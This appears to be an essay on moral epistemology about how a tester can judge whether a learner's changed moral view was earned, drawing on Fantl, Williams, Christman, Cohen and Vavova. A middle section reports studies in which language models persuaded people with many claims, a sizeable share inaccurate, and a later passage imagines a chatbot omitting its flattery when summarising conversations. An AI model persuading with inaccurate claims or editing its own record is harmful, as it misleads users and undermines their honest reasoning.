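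In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, James Simpson (2024) rejects the first step instead. He knows that his wife's birthday is 28 January. But if her mother produced a convincing forged birth certificate for 26 January and claimed to have lied about the date for years, he couldn't reasonably dismiss this evidence, and he recognises that in advance. So knowing something doesn't put him in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading. If Simpson is right, Grace still has to consider how strong Simon's argument is, even if she knows that Tom's life matters equally.

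### Keeping a view without an answer

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl defends people in Grace's position who stand firm. He calls an argument *apparently flawless* if someone has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. We still trust arithmetic after seeing a trick proof of this kind, and Fantl argues that we can likewise keep our knowledge on controversial questions, including moral ones.

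Sometimes the reason is that the person has evidence that others lack. A murderer who can't explain why someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon still remembers committing the murder. Grace has a similar advantage over Simon, who has never met Tom. Fantl also wants to cover arguments that would convince many people even if they had all of Grace's evidence.

He reasons that on any controversial question, clever people are trying to construct convincing arguments for each side, often with methods an outsider can't judge. So Grace should expect some arguments against her view to look flawless to her even if she is right. Finding one is only weak evidence that she is wrong, just as Paula's objection was for Martin once he expected it either way.

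Suppose Grace starts out 95 per cent sure that she is right, and so that Simon's argument is misleading. She knows no health economics, so 60 per cent of misleading arguments of this kind would look flawless to her, as would 70 per cent of sound ones. After failing to find a flaw, her confidence should be:

(0.95 × 0.6) ÷ (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 0.94

Grace can keep her view partly because she is an amateur. A health economist who shared it would be harder to fool. If only 5 per cent of misleading arguments but 90 per cent of sound ones would look flawless to the economist, then failing to find a flaw should reduce the economist's confidence from 0.95 to 0.51.

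Fantl thinks that Grace should also give little weight to how convincing Simon's steps seem, because she is a poor judge of such steps. He thinks this even though hearing the argument itself might seem to be stronger evidence than the bare fact that she can't fault it. He uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that ruins most people's logic. That person should distrust her answer, even if the drug didn't affect her.

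The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that amateurs are just as easily fooled by arguments for their own side. Fantl replies that a person may be good at judging one kind of evidence and bad at judging another. Someone who can't assess climate data can still know that people are warming the planet, because she can tell that the scientists agree. Similarly, Grace may be an excellent judge of Tom even if she is a poor judge of surveys. But the reviewer doubts that the evidence a person understands is a fair sample of all the evidence, and thinks people should suspend judgment when their sample may not be fair. This is a reasonable worry about Grace, whose evidence comes from one home, perhaps an unusually kind one. It counts more against her opinions about disabled people in general than against her beliefs about Tom.

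The reviewer also thinks that expert opinion explains what Fantl explains by amateurism. The logician Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are true. A beginner who can't fault his argument can go on rejecting contradictions because most logicians do, but if she didn't know what logicians thought, she would no longer know that contradictions are false. On that explanation, Grace's view would be vulnerable to an argument she can't fault, since moral philosophers disagree about how hospitals should ration treatment.

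In another of the reviewer's cases, a novice and an expert both know something and then hear the same apparently flawless argument against it. On Fantl's account, the expert may lose her knowledge while the novice, watching her change her mind, keeps his. The reviewer says this can't be right. Fantl accepts that experts should be more easily persuaded, because an expert can't tell herself that she would have missed the flaw anyway. But he also says that everyone should take an argument more seriously when an expert can't fault it. So a novice who sees the expert change her mind has learned something new and should become less confident too.

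Fantl also admits that amateurs must sometimes give up their confidence. Suppose a surgeon tells you that you have broken a bone in your wrist. You then see your X-ray on the desk of your employer's doctor, with a note that there is no visible fracture. You can't read X-rays, but you no longer know that the bone is broken. Fantl says the difference is that you had no reason to expect this X-ray, whereas people with controversial views should expect arguments against them. If you had been certain that your employer's doctor would produce evidence like this, you could have stayed confident.

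A teacher can create that expectation deliberately, as the retreat leader did when he warned Martin about his friends. Martin could then use Fantl's defence word for word. The reviewer has a related fear that people will acquire some knowledge and then avoid anything that might challenge it, which the review calls "ostrich epistemology". Fantl answers that his principle protects only people who really know, and that a principle can be true even if people find it hard to apply.

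That is a fair answer in philosophy, but it doesn't help a tester, who can't assume that the learner knows anything. Gregory Stoutenburg, in his review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, concludes that we must choose between dogmatism and scepticism about whether we know ordinary controversial claims. A tester doesn't need to make that choice. Both Grace and Martin might say, "I can't answer you, but I haven't changed my mind," so she would learn very little from hearing it.

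### What Grace learned from Tom

In her first month at the home, Grace thought Tom was unaware of most of what went on around him. Then she noticed he hummed when he was comfortable and went quiet when something hurt. He waited by the front door on Thursdays, when his sister visited. After his room-mate died, he hardly ate for four days. Each observation gave her a reason to doubt her old belief that he was hardly aware enough to benefit from care. She has forgotten most of what else she noticed, and would now just say it is obvious that he matters. Fantl thinks such a feeling of obviousness can sometimes provide knowledge, perhaps because it draws on a lifetime of evidence.

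Some of what Grace learned came from testimony. Maureen, another resident, told her that she minded being pitied far more than she minded her wheelchair. Grace took her word for it, but she didn't defer to Maureen as Martin deferred to the retreat leader. Maureen described her own life, which she was in a good position to know about, and Grace drew the moral conclusion herself. Grace also learned through sympathy. She had lost her father the year before, and she recognised grief in Tom when a colleague thought he had a stomach bug.

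None of this taught her to debate. She has a good reply to Simon, which is that most people in his survey have probably never met anyone like Tom and are guessing about his life, much as she did at 24. She could also deny that doing the most good is all that matters when a hospital decides whom to treat. But she doesn't realise that what she knows about Tom bears on a survey. Simon would have spotted the reply quickly if he had been arguing her side, and he could have argued it well without caring about Tom at all. Skill in argument mostly shows how quickly people can turn what they know into replies, so a tester who relies on it will favour debaters over carers.

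Experience can mislead people too. Grace is fond of Tom and may see contentment in him because believing he is content makes her work easier to bear. Carers who saw nothing in the residents may have left years ago, and residents who depend on the staff may tell them what they want to hear. A tester can check some of this without asking Grace to argue. Suppose Tom once had an abscess under a tooth that a dentist found only after three weeks. The tester could take silent recordings of Tom made before Grace worked there, some from those weeks and some from when he was healthy, and ask her which are which. If she does much better than a stranger, she has learned to read him. This wouldn't prove that hospitals should treat him equally, but it would be evidence that relevant experience had shaped her view.

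### Persuasion by volume

Simon can talk only so fast, a limit that language models don't share. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade participants of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, the models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

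The researchers tried eight sets of instructions. The most effective, which was to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than that simple instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The number of checkable claims the model made mattered much more, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points.

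More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

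The models seem to have persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and to have made more mistakes as they did so. The false claims themselves don't appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no detectable difference to persuasion either.

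Someone who gives up a view after such a conversation may have heard six or seven false claims that she had no time to check. She need not have reasoned badly, because, like the car owner listening to Doug, she was given what looks like strong evidence, and it would be odd to ignore it. Changing her mind therefore doesn't show that she had no good reasons for her view, or even that she heard a good objection to it.

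AI systems can be more persuasive than even highly skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

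Of the participants who at first opposed the position they were assigned to hear defended, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with the various groups of human persuaders. The positions had the same merits whoever defended them, so the difference came from the persuader. These were opinions about government policy, which many participants may never have thought about much, and Grace's view of Tom might be much harder to shift. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

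A stronger challenger changes what a tester can learn from either result. All the figures in the table are invented, and the first row repeats the earlier calculation. The probability that the view was earned starts at 0.5.

| Challenger | Earned views that survive | Unearned views that survive | Probability earned, after surviving | Probability earned, after collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
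| Champion debater | 60% | 25% | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| AI at full speed | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.44 |

With these figures, surviving the AI's arguments is better evidence that a view was earned than surviving an ordinary opponent's, as Mayo's idea of a severe test would suggest. But a collapse barely lowers the probability that the view was earned, because most earned views collapse too.

### Finding out why a view collapsed

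Suppose an AI puts Simon's case to Grace and she gives up her view that evening. She may have picked the view up from her colleagues and never had good reasons for it. She may have learned it from Tom and still have been wrong, as people can be when they respond well to incomplete evidence. Or the AI may be able to talk almost anyone out of almost any view.

To check whether the AI won by speed and volume, the tester could give Grace a two-page written version of the same objection, with the false claims corrected, and a month to look up the rest. If she then returns to her view and can say which step she rejects, it probably did. If she returns without an explanation, the result is harder to interpret. Much of the effect in the 2025 experiments faded within a month, but Martin might also return to his view after an argument simply because he had gone back to the people at the retreat.

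The tester could also have the AI argue against Simon's view. If it talks carers out of Grace's view and other people out of Simon's at about the same rate, its success with Grace is almost no evidence of who is right. If it succeeds far more often against her view, even when it argues at human speed and makes only accurate claims, she should take the objection more seriously.

She could then take the objection to people who share Grace's view and are better at defending it, such as disability campaigners and philosophers, with no time limit. If they find the reply about the survey, Grace gave up too soon. If they can't answer the objection after months of trying, and some of them change their minds, the objection may well defeat the view. In that case Grace responded as a good learner should, and a tester who recorded a failure would have penalized her for it.

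We can also learn from what Grace still believes afterwards. If her view grew out of her years with Tom, she should still believe that he knows his sister and grieved for his room-mate, even after Simon's argument has persuaded her about hospital queues. Someone who had only repeated her colleagues' views might drop all of them at once, and might do so just as quickly after a weak objection or a disapproving look. She would probably also do badly with the silent recordings.

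These explanations can be true together. An AI can overwhelm someone whose view was unearned, and a carer can pick up her view partly from Tom and partly from the staff room. To separate those two influences, the tester would have to find out what Grace thought before she met Tom, and what was happening each time she changed her mind.

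## Asking how the view was produced

A tester who asks what Grace believed before she met Tom is investigating where her view came from, not whether it survives objections. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed an *origin test* of this kind for beliefs that support somebody's power. His test is whether the people who hold such a belief would keep it if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, quotes Williams on the clearest cases: if someone learns that the "sole reason" she accepts a moral claim is that another person's power made her accept it, she "will have no reason to go on accepting it".

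Suppose the retreat leader also teaches Martin that decent people give a tenth of their income to the group. Martin later learns that the leader lives on this money and kept members short of sleep to make them agreeable. If Martin can find no other reason to believe in the duty, he should stop believing in it. The leader had a financial motive to teach the duty whether or not it was real, so his teaching is hardly evidence for it. Aytac describes the fault as a kind of circularity. A government that brainwashes its citizens into accepting its rule can't justify its rule by pointing out that they accept it.

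The word "sole" limits the test. Aytac notes that compulsory schooling rests on threats, such as taking children away from parents who refuse to send them. But a girl who learned fractions in such a school can check what she was taught by cutting up a cake, so the government's power is not her only reason to believe it.

Aytac objects that beliefs can fail the test even when nobody forced them on anyone. Some people accept their state's authority because its power over others is part of their identity, as when a citizen of an empire takes pride in its colonies. The empire doesn't coerce him, but its power is still the reason he accepts its authority. Aytac concludes that the test is a poor guide to whether a state dominates its subjects, which is what Williams wanted to know. For judging moral updates, the objection counts more for the test than against it, because the proud citizen's view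 is unearned even if nobody has dominated him.

### Whether the learner would have resisted

John Christman looked at the origins of values to decide when a person is *autonomous*, or governs herself. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991), he uses "desire" broadly enough to include values, but leaves open whether his account also applies to beliefs. Mele (1993) quotes the account's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person paid attention to how the desire was developing and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

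Martin didn't resist at the retreat, but he was too tired to reflect properly, so he fails Christman's self-reflection condition. Williams would ask what Martin would think now if he knew the whole story, whereas Christman's conditions concern what he would have done while it was happening.

Christman later changed the account. In the 2009 version, quoted in Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), a person is autonomous only if reflecting on a value in light of its history would not leave her *alienated* from it, feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. Quante thinks this is too weak, because Christman seems to rule out only deep alienation, and people can be in serious conflict with a value without breaking down over it. Martin could pass this test even if he winced whenever he remembered the retreat.

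Neither autonomy nor self-determination is the same as having earned an update. Christman remarks that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, a woman who admires vegetarians might pay a hypnotist to make her disapprove of meat. Under the 1991 conditions, trying hard to forget her neighbour's pigs would also count against Ruth's autonomy, even though she would still have learned something from them.

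### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (Cohen 2000) that he picked Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish *analytic* truths, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what the words mean, from *synthetic* truths, which are true for some more substantial reason. The next year he read a famous article by Harvard's W. V. Quine, who argued that no such distinction exists. After working hard on Quine's arguments and reading other philosophers' articles about them, Cohen decided that the arguments were not good.

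Cohen would have done well in a survival test. He had considered the strongest opponent's arguments in the opponent's own words, tried not to believe something merely because he wanted to, and kept his view. But most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he couldn't believe this was an accident. He concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to accept it.

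Cohen had the same worry about his politics. He grew up in a communist home in Montreal and remained a firm egalitarian. If he discovered an identical twin from a moderate home who was relaxed about some inequality, he wrote, it would shake his confidence, even if the twin had no new argument. He then put the worry as a general argument:

1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you lack good reason to.
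2. You lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds than those who disagree.

It follows that such people are irrational. Cohen found this hard to accept and was not sure the argument was sound, but he couldn't easily say what was wrong with it. He exempted people who believe the earth is round, since they can reasonably say their grounds are overwhelming. He also considered the reply that each community knows the deeper arguments for its own view. He answered that this may be true, but someone at Oxford has no reason to think the case against the distinction is any shallower at Harvard.

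The argument is awkward for the survival test because Cohen aimed it at beliefs that people have already reflected on and kept. His twins have heard each other's objections and learned how to answer them.

### When the discovery matters

A cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory also supports the belief. If someone told Ruth that she disapproves of meat only because she happened to live near a pig farm, she could similarly reply that living there was luck, but it let her find out how the pigs lived.

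According to Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), White thinks Cohen's real trouble is disagreement, because intelligent people had considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. White also considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen knows what they would have thought. White grants that Cohen should still worry in that case, but thinks the worry is still about disagreement.

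Vavova replies that learning what caused a belief can be evidence of error even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire country, a citizen who found out would have good reason to doubt her beliefs, even though all her neighbours shared them. The same would be true in a country where one AI system had taught everybody.

Her main example is an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly people. The experimenters then tell you in a letter that half the participants saw a version of the video with hidden cues, and that all of them interpreted the data as the cues suggested. They won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably answer, "Pet therapy does work, so luckily I must have been in the other half." There is a 50 per cent chance that the cues distorted your judgment,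 and you can't rule that out by relying on the same judgment.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. White had feared that such a rule would lead to general scepticism, since nobody can check all of their reasoning from outside.

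On her account, what Cohen should do depends on what else he knows. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, yet students' opinions depended on which they attended. If there is a right answer, one of the schools was leading its students to a wrong one, and he could rule out Oxford only by assuming his own view was correct. So he should have become less confident. But suppose he had known that Quine was very charismatic and that A. J. Ayer, Oxford's best-known philosopher on the subject, was a bore. He might then have had reason to think Harvard's students were more likely to be following their teacher than weighing his arguments, and could have kept his belief.

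The same reasoning distinguishes Martin's case from Ruth's. Exhaustion and praise can make people accept false views as easily as true ones, and Martin can see this without deciding whether eating meat is wrong. Ruth has no similar reason to think that a visit to a farm misled her.

Many cases are less clear. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which learning what caused a belief gives someone a reason to worry but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the person then has a reason to do something about the worry. They could find a good opponent, so asking where their views came from can help people decide which ones most need challenging.

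### Teaching the opposite view

Cohen's case suggests that a tester can ask of any teacher whether that teacher could have used the same methods to make the opposite view equally robust. If so, the robustness of the learner's view is weak evidence about the reasons for it, because the view would have been just as robust if those reasons had favoured the other side.

A randomised comparison could answer this *symmetry question*. Suppose a tester recruits 400 people who have no settled opinion about whether it is wrong to keep animals in zoos. She randomly assigns 200 to an AI teacher that argues it is wrong, and the rest to the same AI arguing that it is fine. Both groups get the same number of lessons under the same rules. A month later, independent challengers make the best case they can against whatever each person has come to believe. Here is one possible result, with invented figures.

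| | AI argues that zoos are wrong | AI argues that zoos are fine |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 200 | 200 |
| Adopt the AI's view | 160 | 60 |
| Still hold it after the challenge | 120 | 45 |

To answer the symmetry question, the tester has to count everyone she assigned. The AI produced a robust view in 60 per cent of one group and only 22.5 per cent of the other. If she looked only at people who adopted the view, she would find that 75 per cent kept it in each group and wrongly conclude that the AI could have defended either view equally well. The few people it persuaded that zoos are fine may have been unusually stubborn or unusually trusting.

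Because she assigned people at random, she can also estimate how many would have defended either view. When the AI argues that zoos are fine, at most about 45 people in every 200 end up firmly believing it. So at least about 75 of the 120 who firmly believe that zoos are wrong would not have become equally firm believers in the opposite. If the AI had produced 120 firm believers in each group, all 120 might have defended whichever view the AI gave them. At least 40 would have, because the two sets of 120 add up to 40 more than the 200 people in a group.

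AI makes this comparison much easier, because the same system will argue either side on request. The Hong Kong study, in which a chatbot made people both stricter and more lenient, came close to this comparison, but nobody challenged the new ratings afterwards. The retreat leader would probably refuse to run a weekend that praised people for eating meat. The tester could look for another retreat that used the same methods to teach the opposite, but different people would have chosen to go there.

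A lopsided result doesn't prove that people were following good reasons. They may have leaned towards one answer from the start, which researchers could check by testing a third group that gets no lessons. They may prefer the answer that suits them, as slaveholders did, but this is less likely if zookeepers and people who never visit zoos both resist the same lessons. Or the AI may argue one side better because it was trained on more writing on that side.

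An even result doesn't prove that the view is false, either. Suppose the AI could make one group sure that zoos are wrong and another group equally sure that they are not. If there is a right answer, one of the groups has it. A learner who discovers that her teacher could have done this should therefore return to roughly the confidence she had before the lessons, unless she has other evidence. If she was undecided then, she should be undecided again rather than adopt the opposite view. Some members of both groups may even have earned their updates, if there are good reasons on each side and each group heard only the reasons for one.

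The answer also depends on what counts as the same method. A geography teacher could probably convince small children that the earth is flat by lying to them, but not by having them measure shadows in different towns on the same day, however much they liked her. Her ability to mislead them by lying doesn't undermine what they learned from the shadows. The tester therefore has to keep the number of lessons and the teacher's rules the same on both sides, including any rule against lying or hiding evidence. If an AI needs to invent facts to defend one view but not the other, its methods differ.

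### A teacher who prepares the story

A teacher can prepare learners to hear how he taught them, just as he can prepare them for objections. The retreat leader might tell Martin, "People will say that we kept you awake and made a fuss of you. Of course we did. It took thirty years of advertising to make you eat meat, and nobody asked your permission for that." When Martin later hears exactly how the retreat worked, he is untroubled, so he appears to pass Williams's test.

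Christman saw this problem in a proposal by Robert Young, who thought that people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning how their upbringing produced it. Christman objected that the conditioning might be strong enough to control their reaction to that discovery too.

The leader also has a point about advertising. Martin's old view came from his parents, his school canteen and the supermarket, and he had never earned it. But anybody can say "you only believe that because" about almost any view, and a manipulator can use it to clear away the old view before supplying a new one. In 1840 a Southerner could truthfully have told a Boston abolitionist, "If you had grown up in Charleston, you would defend slavery," but that was a poor reason to stop opposing it. On Vavova's account, the abolitionist could have asked whether Boston or Charleston was the better place to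 hear both sides, and answered without assuming that slavery was wrong.

A teacher can also hide or rewrite the history of how a view was produced. Christman's 2009 version requires the person to reflect on an adequate description of that history, and someone has to supply the description. The leader can call the sleepless nights a vigil. He can persuade Martin that Martin had doubts about eating meat since childhood, and twenty friendly people will say they remember him mentioning it. A chatbot that summarises its past conversations for a user could leave out the flattery and keep the arguments. For most people, a tester will find few records that the teacher could not have edited.

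Even with a complete and accurate history of how her view was produced, a learner must still judge that history, and the teacher may have shaped her standards for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a regress. If manipulation can distort a person's desires, it can also distort her reflection on those desires, so her reflection needs checking too, and so does each further check. Christman adds that someone could manipulate a whole life coherently, so a learner's failure to find any conflict among her values does not show that they are her own.

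Vavova's principle doesn't remove this difficulty. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every other belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. Her principle doesn't require him to revise his belief in the distinction, because if he set it aside he would have no independent beliefs left to judge it with. This is a sensible way to avoid general scepticism, but it also means that the more of a learner's outlook a teacher has formed, the fewer independent beliefs the learner has for judging his teaching, and the weaker her reasons for doubt will seem to her.

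Before people go on a retreat, a tester could ask them to write down which methods of persuasion they would resent. Martin might have written "keeping me awake" and would then have to explain why he no longer minds. He could have a good explanation, since people sometimes learn that a method they disliked was useful.

She could also describe the same methods being used to teach a different conclusion. Suppose she tells Martin about a hunting lodge where the host keeps guests short of sleep, discourages them from calling home, praises those who enjoy killing deer and goes cold on those who don't. If Martin calls this brainwashing but says that his own retreat opened his eyes, his judgment of the methods probably depends on what they taught. The leader can warn him about hunting lodges too, but would then have to explain why the methods are acceptable only when he uses them.

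### Three cases compared

Suppose that buying pork from factory farms is wrong, as Martin came to believe at the retreat. If the leader prepared him well, Martin may pass a survival test, and a tester might wrongly conclude that he earned his view. She would see her mistake if she read a good record of the retreat. But Martin would make a different mistake if he read the record and went back to buying pork because of it. He would have learned that he lacked a good reason for his view, and would still need to find out whether there is one.

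Ruth is in nearly the opposite position if she goes further than Martin and concludes that nobody anywhere should raise animals for food. Suppose she is wrong, because of the families who herd goats where no crops will grow. A tester could examine the whole history of her view, including the pig farm, the books and the quarrel with her brother, and find no sign of manipulation or deference. A tester who already knew that herders mattered might notice that none of the books was by one. A herder arguing with Ruth could expose the mistake in an afternoon, but if Ruth conceded, that would not show that her update was unearned.

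An honest teacher with great influence is harder to assess. Miriam has taught ethics in a small town for thirty years, and most adults there share her view that doctors should tell dying patients the truth. She teaches objections fairly, and her former pupils defend the view well against any challenger. A tester learns only a little from this, because they could have done just as well if she had instead trained them to resist objections.

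If Miriam asks where her pupils' view came from, she finds that they would probably think differently had they grown up in the next town. That alone is a weak reason for doubt. If people in the next town have never discussed the question, her pupils have an obvious advantage. But the next town may have an equally honest teacher whose pupils are equally sure that doctors should sometimes keep quiet. In that case, the pupils in both towns are in Cohen's position, and all of them should be less confident.

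Although Miriam was honest, her pupils may have agreed with her because they admired her, not because of her reasons. To find out, she could tell her pupils the plan, then argue for one side in a randomly chosen half of her classes and for the other side in the rest, making the best case she honestly can each time. A duller colleague could do the same with the same notes. If both teachers' pupils mostly adopt the side they heard, the notes probably make a persuasive case for each side, and the pupils need to hear both. If only Miriam's pupils do, they are probably responding to her more than to the reasons in the notes.
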